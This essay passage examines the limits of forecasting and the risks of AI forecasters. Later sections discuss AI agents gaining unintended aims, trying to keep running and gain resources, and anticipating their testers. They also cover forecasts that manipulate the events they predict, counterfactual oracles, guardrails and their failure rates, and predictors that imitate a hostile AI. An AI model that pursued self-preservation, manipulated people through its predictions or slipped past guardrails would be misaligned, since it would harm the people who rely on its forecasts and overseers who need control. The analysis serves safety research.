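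A forecast can also help cause the event it predicts. If a respected forecaster gives a bank a high chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make the failure almost certain. These effects are probably small in today's tournaments, because few people involved in the events pay attention to the forecasts. The effects could become important if governments came to rely on AI forecasters.

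### Limits in studies of social prediction

Hofman, Sharma and Watts write in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* that the predictability of social outcomes varies enormously. A study of 50,000 mobile phone users found that in any given hour people were at their most-visited location 70% of the time, so a very simple rule would predict their whereabouts fairly well. At the other extreme, some consider events like the 2008 financial crisis impossible to predict in any useful way. Hofman and colleagues wrote that the theoretical limit of prediction was still unknown for most complex social systems.

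One of the largest attempts to find a practical limit concerned children's lives. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams of researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The measure was

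*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction / squared error of always predicting the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best predictions were to the actual outcomes.

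Such agreement might mean that the teams had reached the limit, or that they were all missing the same information. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75, because that term he was attending an online school from the basement and often played video games instead. No survey at age nine could have recorded this, but it could have asked about the kind of help another child received from an elderly neighbour, who got her ready for school each morning. Learning error may also have mattered, since the teams had only 2,121 families with known outcomes from which to learn how thousands of variables interact.

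AI forecasters and Pros are in a similar position to the 160 teams. They read much of the same news, so similar scores could mean that they lack the same information.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, used 852 million Twitter posts from one month to try to predict how often users would share a post containing a link, before anyone had seen it. Their best model reached an *R*² of 0.48 on the posts with the fullest data. The author's past success alone did almost as well as all the variables together. In simulations, a forecaster who knew exactly how appealing each post was could predict much better, but small errors in that knowledge removed much of the advantage.

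Part of their argument for intrinsic randomness is weak, however. An earlier model of Twitter posts was very well calibrated but explained only about a third of the variation. They infer that some of the remaining error must be due to chance, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without using all the available information.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, and both predictions support their wider case that people can keep control of advanced AI.

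Narayanan and Kapoor start from chess, where computers win because they can calculate long sequences of moves much faster than people. They think few real-world tasks depend so heavily on speed. They also think geopolitical forecasting has a high irreducible error and that trained people are already close to that limit. They allow for one possible exception, an advantage that comes only from people's imperfect calibration, but are unsure whether to count it.

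The argument about speed is weaker than it looks, because speed can improve a forecast even when the event unfolds slowly. It lets a forecaster read more sources, build more models and check more precedents before a deadline. People also have other limitations that a computer can easily reduce, such as random scatter in their judgments. But Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with teams whose tools already make up for some of these weaknesses.

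The essay gives no measurement to support its claim that people are close to the limit. The children's study, which Narayanan co-authored with Salganik, fits his view, but predicting school grades six years ahead is very different from predicting elections. The near ties in Metaculus's 2026 tournaments are also consistent with his view, but they would be consistent with AI improving steadily and happening to reach human level that year, too.

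### Football and films

A study of prediction markets is closer to the question, because it compares sophisticated forecasters with very simple ones. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared betting markets with statistical models on thousands of American football games. The simplest model gave the home team a 58% chance of winning every game. A slightly better one used both teams' records:

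chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (home team's share of wins − visitors' share of wins) / 2

If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors had won 8, this gives 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50) / 2, or about 71%. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error.

| Method | Typical error in the final points margin | Brier score for the winner |
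|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 14.5 | 0.24 |
| Home advantage and past results | 13.7 | 0.22 |
| Betting market | 13.3 | 0.21 |

The market's error was only 3% smaller than the better model's, even though gamblers knew about injuries, tactics and much else. In baseball there was almost no difference.

Goel and colleagues compared two sets of forecasts of opening-weekend revenue for 97 films. One came from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade with play money, and the other from a model that used only the number of screens and the number of web searches for each film. The market was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9 and the model by a factor of 2.0 (errors of 0.65 and 0.69 on a logarithmic scale, a difference of 6%). Predicting the average revenue for every film was typically wrong by a factor of 6.7.

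Goel and colleagues suggest that prediction may be severely limited, because forecasts based on only two or three facts were nearly as accurate as the best anyone achieved. This is reasonable evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't prove a limit, since traders and models could both have lacked information that would have helped.

### Alexander's reply

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, has used its results to argue that AI forecasters will level off near the human level. Scott Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He gave about a 30% chance to a plateau and about a 70% chance to AI going far beyond people.

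Alexander's main objection is that organisers design sport to be uncertain. Salary caps and player drafts keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a game with an obvious winner. He also points out that 3% sounds small only because nobody can predict most of a football result. A model based on the teams' records reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much as the records did.

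Goel and colleagues had anticipated the objection about sport and separately tested games between winning and losing teams. The two markets had errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points and the model 13.5, so the gap was still small. Alexander also had an AI repeat the study with recent sports bets. It reported almost the same result, but he could not follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result.

His stronger evidence compares betting markets on football with Metaculus Pros. The markets beat a forecaster who always says 50% by about 0.04 Brier points, while the Pros beat the same forecaster by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions. The 0.13 figure slightly exaggerates the Pros' skill, because always saying 30% would gain 0.04 of it if about 70% of their questions ended in No. A similar correction for home advantage reduces the markets' gain to about 0.03. The Pros' remaining gain of 0.09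 is still about three times as large.

Politics is therefore more predictable than football, but that doesn't mean there is more room to improve on the best human forecasters. The Pros' score of about 0.12 could reflect mostly irreducible or mostly avoidable error, and their gain over a naive forecaster is consistent with either.

Alexander estimates how much room remains using three analogies and a rough scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, professional superforecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. For each analogy, he imagines events that skilled traders price at 50% and that then happen, and asks what probability an ideal forecaster would have given them on average. The last column, which is not Alexander's, gives the ideal forecaster's expected Brier gain over the market on such questions if both are calibrated.

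| The ideal forecaster's lead over the best people is like | Score | Average probability | Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead of prediction markets over simple models in 2010 | 56 | 54% | 0.02 |
| The lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 0.03 |
| The lead of the best chess programs over top players | 85 | 62% | 0.06 |

Even an average of 54% would take considerable skill. A forecaster could achieve it by sorting the market's 50% questions into two equal groups, one with a true chance of 64% and the other with 36%. Of the events that happen, 64% would come from the first group and 36% from the second, so the average forecast for those events would be 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%. For the highest estimate, 62%, the two groups would need true chances of about 75% and 25%.

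Both analogies are weak evidence. The first assumes that the next improvement will be as large as an earlier one from a different technology, and there is no particular reason it should be. The second depends on Samotsvety's published record, which puts the team at about 50 on Alexander's scale. Alexander acknowledges that the team chose which results to publish, and that a reviewer suggested 40 for messier real-world conditions. If 40 is right, Samotsvety's lead over ordinary superforecasters shrinks from 15 points to 5, and the same calculation gives an ideal score of 45 instead of 65.

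Top chess players now need an advantage of about 2.4 pawns to compete with the best programs. Alexander rounds this up to three and converts it into forecasting points using the gap between Samotsvety and the Pros. A deeper problem with this analogy is that chess involves no luck and both players can see the whole board, so perfect play has no irreducible uncertainty. How far people fall short of perfect chess is therefore weak evidence of how much a forecaster can learn from incomplete news reports.

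Alexander says that some of his numbers are napkin calculations that relied partly on AI, and that the true figure could be completely different. His estimates are useful for showing what different limits would mean in practice, but they are hardly evidence for any particular limit. It is much more certain that there is some room for improvement above human level, because combining forecasts still improves on busy markets.

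### What the next two years could show

In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten called Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a great test case and expected a decisive answer within two years. If the recent trend of 0.9 points a month continues, the best systems will rise from about 31 on Metaculus's scale in July 2026 to about 42 in July 2027. The top Pros score 36.

A tournament may struggle to detect a small lead, even over two years. If scores vary as much as they did in the two 2026 seasons, six FutureEval seasons with about 100 shared questions each would be enough to detect a true lead of roughly 2 to 4 head-to-head points. An ideal forecaster like the one in Alexander's lowest estimate would lead a skilled market by about 4 points on questions priced at 50%, and by less on most others. The tournament could therefore miss a lead of that size, but it should easily detect a lead of 10 points.

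A sustained lead by bots over a team of Pros on geopolitical questions would be the clearest evidence for continued gains, especially if the lead remained after researchers corrected both sides' calibration. A bot's victory in the Metaculus Cup would be much weaker evidence, as would a lead on financial or other numeric questions, which Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction doesn't cover.

If the gap between bots and Pros stayed near zero for several more seasons while language models kept improving at other kinds of reasoning, that would be evidence of a plateau. The evidence would be stronger if averaging the bots' forecasts with the Pros' no longer improved on either, since that would suggest that neither group knew anything the other had missed. But Pros increasingly use AI, so a continued tie could also mean that the bots are being compared with forecasts that AI helped produce. Narayanan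 and Kapoor allowed the humans only simple tools, and a fair test would need a team of Pros who agree not to consult AI forecasters.

Researchers could also separate the limits of reasoning from the limits of information by giving successive generations of models the same articles and the same questions about events after the models' training. If newer models stop forecasting better from those articles but improve with additional documents, the articles lacked useful information, and better data could still raise accuracy. If neither newer models nor more documents help, the remaining uncertainty is more likely to come from the events themselves.

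None of these tests would show how much room there is to improve on human forecasts of distant or unprecedented events. Alexander suggests that someone who really understood AI and economics might be able to say almost for certain whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems optimistic, because wars, laws and other events over the next two decades could change the answer, just as later events changed the children's grades. In The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Dan Schwarz, the head of FutureSearch, says that one of the best forecasters he has worked with expects to lose to AI on familiar, near-term questions but to have a large advantage in a world that advanced AI has transformed. Schwarz, whose company sells AI forecasts, thinks AI will overtake people there too, but says this is hard to test until such events start to happen.

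## What a superforecaster-level world model would mean for risk

A forecast affects events only when someone acts on it, so the risk from accurate AI forecasting depends on what people connect the forecaster to. A program that only grades chess moves becomes part of a chess-playing system when another program plays the move it grades highest. Similarly, an AI forecaster could become part of an agent, a system that acts to achieve a goal.

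### From prediction to action

An agent needs the probability of each outcome given each action it could take, a goal that ranks the outcomes, and a way of searching through the actions. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an idealised example called AIXI. Its predictor considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Its planner then works out how much reward each plan would earn if each of those programs described the real world. In simplified form, AIXI chooses the plan with the highest value, where

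value of a plan = sum over programs *q* of 2^(−length of *q* in bits) × reward from the plan if *q* is true

Suppose only two programs fit the observations and one is two bits shorter, which gives it four times the weight (0.8 versus 0.2). Plan A earns 10 points if the shorter program is true and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 8. Plan B earns 7 points either way. AIXI chooses A, but if a new observation rules out the shorter program, B becomes better.

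AIXI's goal is set only by its rewards, so the same predictor would work for an agent with the opposite goal. No computer can run AIXI, because its predictor is uncomputable. Hutter also describes a version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but each extra bit of length doubles the computation, so a limit of only 100 bits multiplies it by about 10³⁰. Real AI agents use much cruder predictions and consider only a few plans, but they combine the same parts.

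A planner needs to predict what an action would change, which most forecasting tournaments don't test. Suppose countries that accept emergency loans default 40% of the time and other countries 5% of the time, but 60% of the borrowers would have defaulted without a loan. Someone who knows only the first two figures will do well on questions about defaults, but a planner who took the difference between them as the effect of a loan would refuse one that cuts the risk by a third.

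On the other hand, a planner often doesn't need calibrated probabilities. If two options have success rates of 85% and 75%, a forecaster who puts them at 50% and 40% still identifies the better one. So for risk, AI's apparent weakness on conditional questions matters more than whether bots score a point above or below the Pros.

### What better prediction adds to a plan

Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must work, and each has an 80% chance of success. The plan works 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%. If each step has an 85% chance, the plan works about 20% of the time.

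Better prediction alone could produce this improvement. If there are two ways to take each step, one with an 85% chance of success and the other with a 75% chance, a planner who can tell which is better raises the chance of success at each step from 80%, the average when choosing at random, to 85%.

This difference is too small for any current tournament to detect, though it could almost double a long plan's chance of success. A forecaster who gives every option 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while one who correctly gives half of them 85% and the other half 75% has an expected score of 0.1575. With the same test and power as in the FutureEval calculation, confirming that gap would take about 2,000 questions, or almost seven years of FutureEval seasons.

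The example assumes that every step offers such a choice, that the steps are independent, that nobody fights back and that no step can be retried. If the planner could notice each failure and retry that step once, the plan would work 66% of the time when each attempt had an 80% chance of success, and 80% of the time when each had an 85% chance. Allowing a second attempt helps much more than adding five points to each step's chance of success. Better prediction therefore matters most for plans that a single visible failure would ruin, such as a coup or a large fraud.

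### An AI system with its own aims

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that AI agents may acquire aims their developers did not intend, either by imitating people or through training that rewards results. They expect many agents to try to keep running and gain resources, because doing so helps achieve almost any aim. A better world model would help such an agent plan and anticipate how people would respond, including the people who test it.

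Forecasting skill is not evidence that a system has such aims, and it doesn't give the system any means of acting on them. Bengio and colleagues compare an AI with no means of acting to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't do anything. However, they note that internet access alone gives an AI a lot of power, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

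Some human behaviour may also be inherently unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson suggest that, if so, even a superintelligence would struggle to gain precise, long-term control over a person. But influencing a large number of people takes much less precision. A fraudulent message that fools one person in 1,000 will fool about 1,000 people if it is sent to a million, and the sender doesn't need to know which ones. Software can also help the sender choose whom to target. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) cites a study in which a program judged people's personalities from their Facebook likes slightly more accurately than their friends did.

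### Private strategic advantage

People could also use an AI forecaster to gain power over others. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the 2025 paper, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that a small group using AI to concentrate power is probably even more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he had become more hopeful about preventing loss of control. He listed surveillance, persuasion and new weapons as dangers, and good forecasts would make each easier to use effectively.

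Astral Codex Ten predicts that companies will ask AI forecasters how much a new product would earn, and that political consultants will ask how each advertisement would change a candidate's chances. A government could ask which of 50 possible threats would make a rival back down. It could also ask human superforecasters, but it would have to tell them what it was considering and wait weeks for an answer. An AI system running on the government's own computers would answer in minutes without revealing the question to outsiders.

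Competition should reduce this advantage. According to Astral Codex Ten, the specialised forecasting companies have little protection against large AI developers copying their methods. If both sides in a negotiation have equally good forecasters, neither gains much. But one side may still have much better information. A government that intercepts its rival's messages, or a platform that holds records on a billion users, can get better forecasts from the same model than those without that data. The reported trading profits also suggest that the owner of the best system has a reason to keep it private.

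### Whether limits on prediction limit power

Forecasting would give much less power if even the best AI could forecast only slightly better than trained people, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict for geopolitics. Heninger and Johnson draw a similar conclusion from chaos, which makes both prediction and planning less useful.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. He also cites an estimate that people can track about three causes and six stages when they imagine how a situation will develop, whereas computer models can include thousands of variables.

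Neither point shows how much more accurate forecasts could be than those of the best humans. The first compares people with other people, so it shows only that ordinary participants were well below the limit of possible accuracy. And the study of children's lives found that extra variables don't always help.

A better reply is that small advantages can add up even when no single forecast is very good. Sotala mentions poker and warfare as activities where skill helps on average even though luck decides many individual outcomes. Someone with a 52% chance of winning a single even bet is hardly better off than someone who guesses. But after 1,000 independent bets of the same size, that person has about an 89% chance of being ahead. Few people have time to research 1,000 bets, but an AI system can do it quickly and cheaply.

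A small forecasting advantage is useful in trading, advertising and any business with many small negotiations. It is much less useful for deciding whether to start a war, because a country with a 52% chance of winning still has a 48% chance of losing. A low limit on forecasting accuracy therefore protects better against a single reckless gamble than against a gradual accumulation of money or influence.

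Speed can also help after an event that nobody predicted. Sotala cites Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner, who argue that superforecasters may not be able to foresee an attack like the one on 11 September 2001, but can forecast its consequences, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. A government that worked out those consequences in an hour could act while its rivals were still discussing them.

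### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

A forecaster can change events without planning to, because people act on its predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this performative prediction and notes that firms with enough of this influence can steer people towards outcomes that earn the firm more. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz as saying that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there.

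In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks an AI how likely her company is to succeed, and whose investors will also see the answer. An answer of 10% would drive them away, making the chance 10%, while 90% would bring in money and raise the chance to 90%. An answer of 80% would also be accurate, though less reliably.

The Brier score doesn't determine which forecast the AI should give. The expected scores are 0.09 for 10%, 0.16 for 80% and 0.09 for 90%. Lower scores are better, so a system that aimed for the best score would avoid 80% but have no reason to prefer success to failure. The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the event.

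*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) warns that a system like this could push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. In the paper's example, an AI predicts that share prices will fall, people sell in response, and prices fall. Even people who don't want prices to fall have a reason to sell, because they lose more if they hold on.

Training on past events doesn't reward this behaviour, because a forecast can't change something that has already happened. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes ways it could still arise, for example if a model compares possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score. The paper proposes having predictors compete in a zero-sum contest, so that making an event easier to predict helps the rival just as much.

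An older solution is the counterfactual oracle, an AI that forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a design in which a machine occasionally hides the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the AI for accuracy. The rest of the time, the AI gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. The AI can't gain anything by manipulating readers, because only unread answers earn a reward.

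Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. For that company, the only forecast that would have come true once people read it was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for the ones people read.

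Heitzig objects that anyone who asks a question will read the answer, so the oracle describes the wrong world, one where nobody reads it. This is a serious problem for the founder, but it matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want a warning about a risk so they can prevent what it predicts. A government that hears there would be an 80% chance of a coup if nobody read the forecast has reason to take precautions.

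The design also fails if people ask a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle's forecast would then have to account for the effects of the second oracle's answer. This would be hard to prevent if millions of people used AI forecasters.

Heitzig suggests answering with a range of probabilities, set by a fixed mathematical rule so that the AI has no choice to make. But the range might be too wide to be useful to the founder.

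An AI can avoid part of the problem by forecasting what would happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Politicians impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents those cases. A forecast above 50% then leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. An AI can still correctly forecast many cases without distancing and few with it.

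*Joint Scoring Rules* notes that a predictor could still manipulate people's choice of action by giving dishonest forecasts about the alternatives. If it falsely predicts disaster for one option and people avoid that option, nobody finds out that the forecast was wrong.

Good calibration doesn't rule out harm either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can be well calibrated to the outcomes they cause and still settle into a bad state where they explain none of the differences between those outcomes.

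### Shared errors

Widespread use of similar forecasters could also make separate institutions fail together. Suppose 20 banks each have a 2% chance of failing in any year because of a disastrous misjudgement. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is far below one in a billion. If they all rely on the same forecast, there is a 2% chance each year that all 20 fail. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a forecasting benchmark would show no difference.

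Banks already share errors through credit ratings and published economic forecasts, and a better shared forecast would reduce mistakes overall. If every bank used the same AI and it cut the yearly error rate from 2% to 1%, average losses would halve, but about once a century every bank would fail together. That could be worse than more frequent, separate failures if healthy banks usually rescue failing ones.

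According to Astral Codex Ten, prediction markets should help when AI forecasters disagree, perhaps because a company or a government has biased one of them. The more accurate forecasters should win money from the rest. But markets can't correct an error that every trader shares, and they give little guidance on questions that won't resolve for decades.

The same article shows how hard it can be to know when to overrule a forecast. Its author, Scott Alexander, asked two AI systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. His political allies are putting much of their money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably outside what the systems do well. He may be right, given how badly forecasters have underestimated AI progress. But anyone can say this about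 an unwelcome forecast, as he more or less admits. An institution would do better to decide in advance which kinds of question it will trust an AI to answer.

Harford also worries that people who ask a machine for forecasts will stop making their own. Scenario planning brings experts and decision makers together to think through possible futures. He also cites research by Tetlock and colleagues showing that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. People who still practise forecasting are also more likely to notice when every AI system is making the same mistake.

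### Predictors without goals

Some researchers hope to avoid the risks of AI agents by building powerful systems that only predict. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed one called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and give probabilities but would not be trained to please people or achieve results in the world. They want to use it for research and as a guardrail for AI agents. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to install a software update, and argues that the predictor would also need independent checks and controls around it.

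Most text records what somebody said, which may be false, so *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model to separate what was said from what is true. If a minister says that peace talks are going well, the training data would record that the minister said so, and the model would separately estimate whether they are. The researchers hope this will stop the model from adopting the aims and deceptions of the people whose words it is trained on.

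They also rule out any training signal that depends on what happens after people see the model's forecasts. This rule allows training on old news, as was done with OpenForecaster, but not picking the version of a forecaster that does best in a live tournament, because a version could win by influencing events.

The paper's main result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

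chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require a long series of coordinated errors, such as rating every step of a harmful plan as safe, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern.

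Both arguments are plausible, but neither is empirical evidence. The researchers specify what the system for relabelling text must achieve, but they don't provide a finished method. Their result doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor.

Honest mistakes could be a problem for a guardrail, because it has to be accurate about very rare events. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, about ten of them will. If the chance is 0.001%, there is only about a 10% chance of any harm at all. But a forecaster who says 0.1% when the truth is 0.001% loses only about a millionth of a point in expected Brier score. A superforecaster's record is therefore almost no evidence that they could estimate such small risks accurately enough for a guardrail.

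It is also easy to turn a predictor into an agent. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that someone could ask Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, carry out the advice and keep feeding back the results. Bengio told Wiblin that he now wants to build an agent from such a predictor by asking it how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes the agent can have similar safety guarantees. Like AIXI, it would combine a predictor with a planner, but its goal would include safety. This design might prevent an AI from developing its own aims, but it wouldn't stop a government with harmful aims from removing the safety goal.

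The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises two other objections. The first is that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might recommend building an AI agent to do it. The second is that learning cause and effect usually requires acting on the world, so a system that only predicts would fall behind AI agents. The second objection seems overstated, because a predictor can learn from other people's experiments and suggest new ones, though it would have to wait for someone to carry them out.

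That delay could matter commercially, and funding could matter too. At the time of the interview, Bengio's organisation LawZero had raised about $35 million, but training a leading model this way would cost billions. When Wiblin asked whether the project might come too late, Bengio replied that it was worth trying even without a guarantee of success.

Hubinger and colleagues had earlier looked for a safe way to use language models as predictors. They treated a model as predicting what text would appear on the internet under certain conditions. A user might specify that a respected research group has just published a paper solving a difficult problem, and the model would predict its contents.

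The danger is that the model may predict a text by a hostile AI. Suppose the model's picture of the world implies that such an AI writes 1% of papers on a subject, and that one in 1,000 of its papers is good enough, compared with one in 100,000 papers by people. The hostile AI would then have written about half of the good enough papers, so an accurate predictor asked for a paper that good would imitate it about half the time. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to an exceptionally strong game of chess, which was probably played by people in 1990 but almost certainly by a computer in 2022.

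Their most cautious suggestion is to ask AI only for work that people could plausibly have done. This gives up much of the benefit, now that AI can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

Today's forecasting bots are not goal-free predictors in either sense. Their language models have had further training, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether such models still work mainly by prediction. The bots' good results therefore don't show that a pure predictor would be safe or forecast equally well.

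### Early warning and policy advice

Accurate forecasts can also prevent disasters. If storing grain costs $10 million and would prevent $200 million of losses in a famine, it is worth doing whenever the chance of famine is above 5%. A better forecast that raises the estimate from 3% to 8% therefore changes the decision, while one that raises it from 40% to 60% doesn't, even though the second improves the expected Brier score 16 times as much.

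For this purpose, low cost may be more useful than superhuman accuracy. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a team of human superforecasters would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so only a few institutions consult them, and only on very important questions. Google DeepMind, for example, asked superforecasters about the risks of one of its AI models. With a cheap AI forecaster, an aid agency could check every region at risk of famine each week.

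AI forecasters could also compare policies, for example by estimating how a cut in police funding would affect crime. Prediction markets can't pay out on such causal questions, because nobody observes what would have happened under the other policy. An AI system can still answer them, but its advice can be trusted only to the extent that there is evidence it understands causes.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI assistants should tell voters what would probably happen under each candidate and leave the choice to them. This could improve public debate, although an error in a popular assistant would mislead millions in the same direction. According to the article, people probably wouldn't listen, since many already repeat false claims that any chatbot could correct, but a long series of good forecasts might gradually earn more trust.

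Public access to good AI forecasters would reduce the advantage of a government or company that has its own. It would also help some people who want to cause harm, unless the provider refuses to answer their questions. Such refusals would barely affect early warnings, because an aid agency can ask where a famine is likely without asking how to cause one.

### Testing plans instead of forecasts

Safety tests could directly measure how forecasting affects planning. Testers could give an AI agent a long task in a simulated world, with and without a strong forecaster, and count how often it succeeds. Detecting an increase from 11% to 20%, as in the ten-step example, would take about 250 attempts with the forecaster and 250 without it, far fewer than the 2,000 questions needed to detect the small difference in Brier score that produces the increase.

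The game Freeciv would be a reasonable first test because researchers could try each possible action and check whether the forecaster identified the best one. If forecasters' Brier scores improved over several generations of models but agents' plans succeeded no more often, progress in forecasting tournaments would be less worrying.

A guardrail needs a larger test because the harms it should prevent are rare. Even if 3,000 independent attempts caused no harm, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the harm rate was below about 0.1%. At that upper limit, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would cause about ten harmful events daily.
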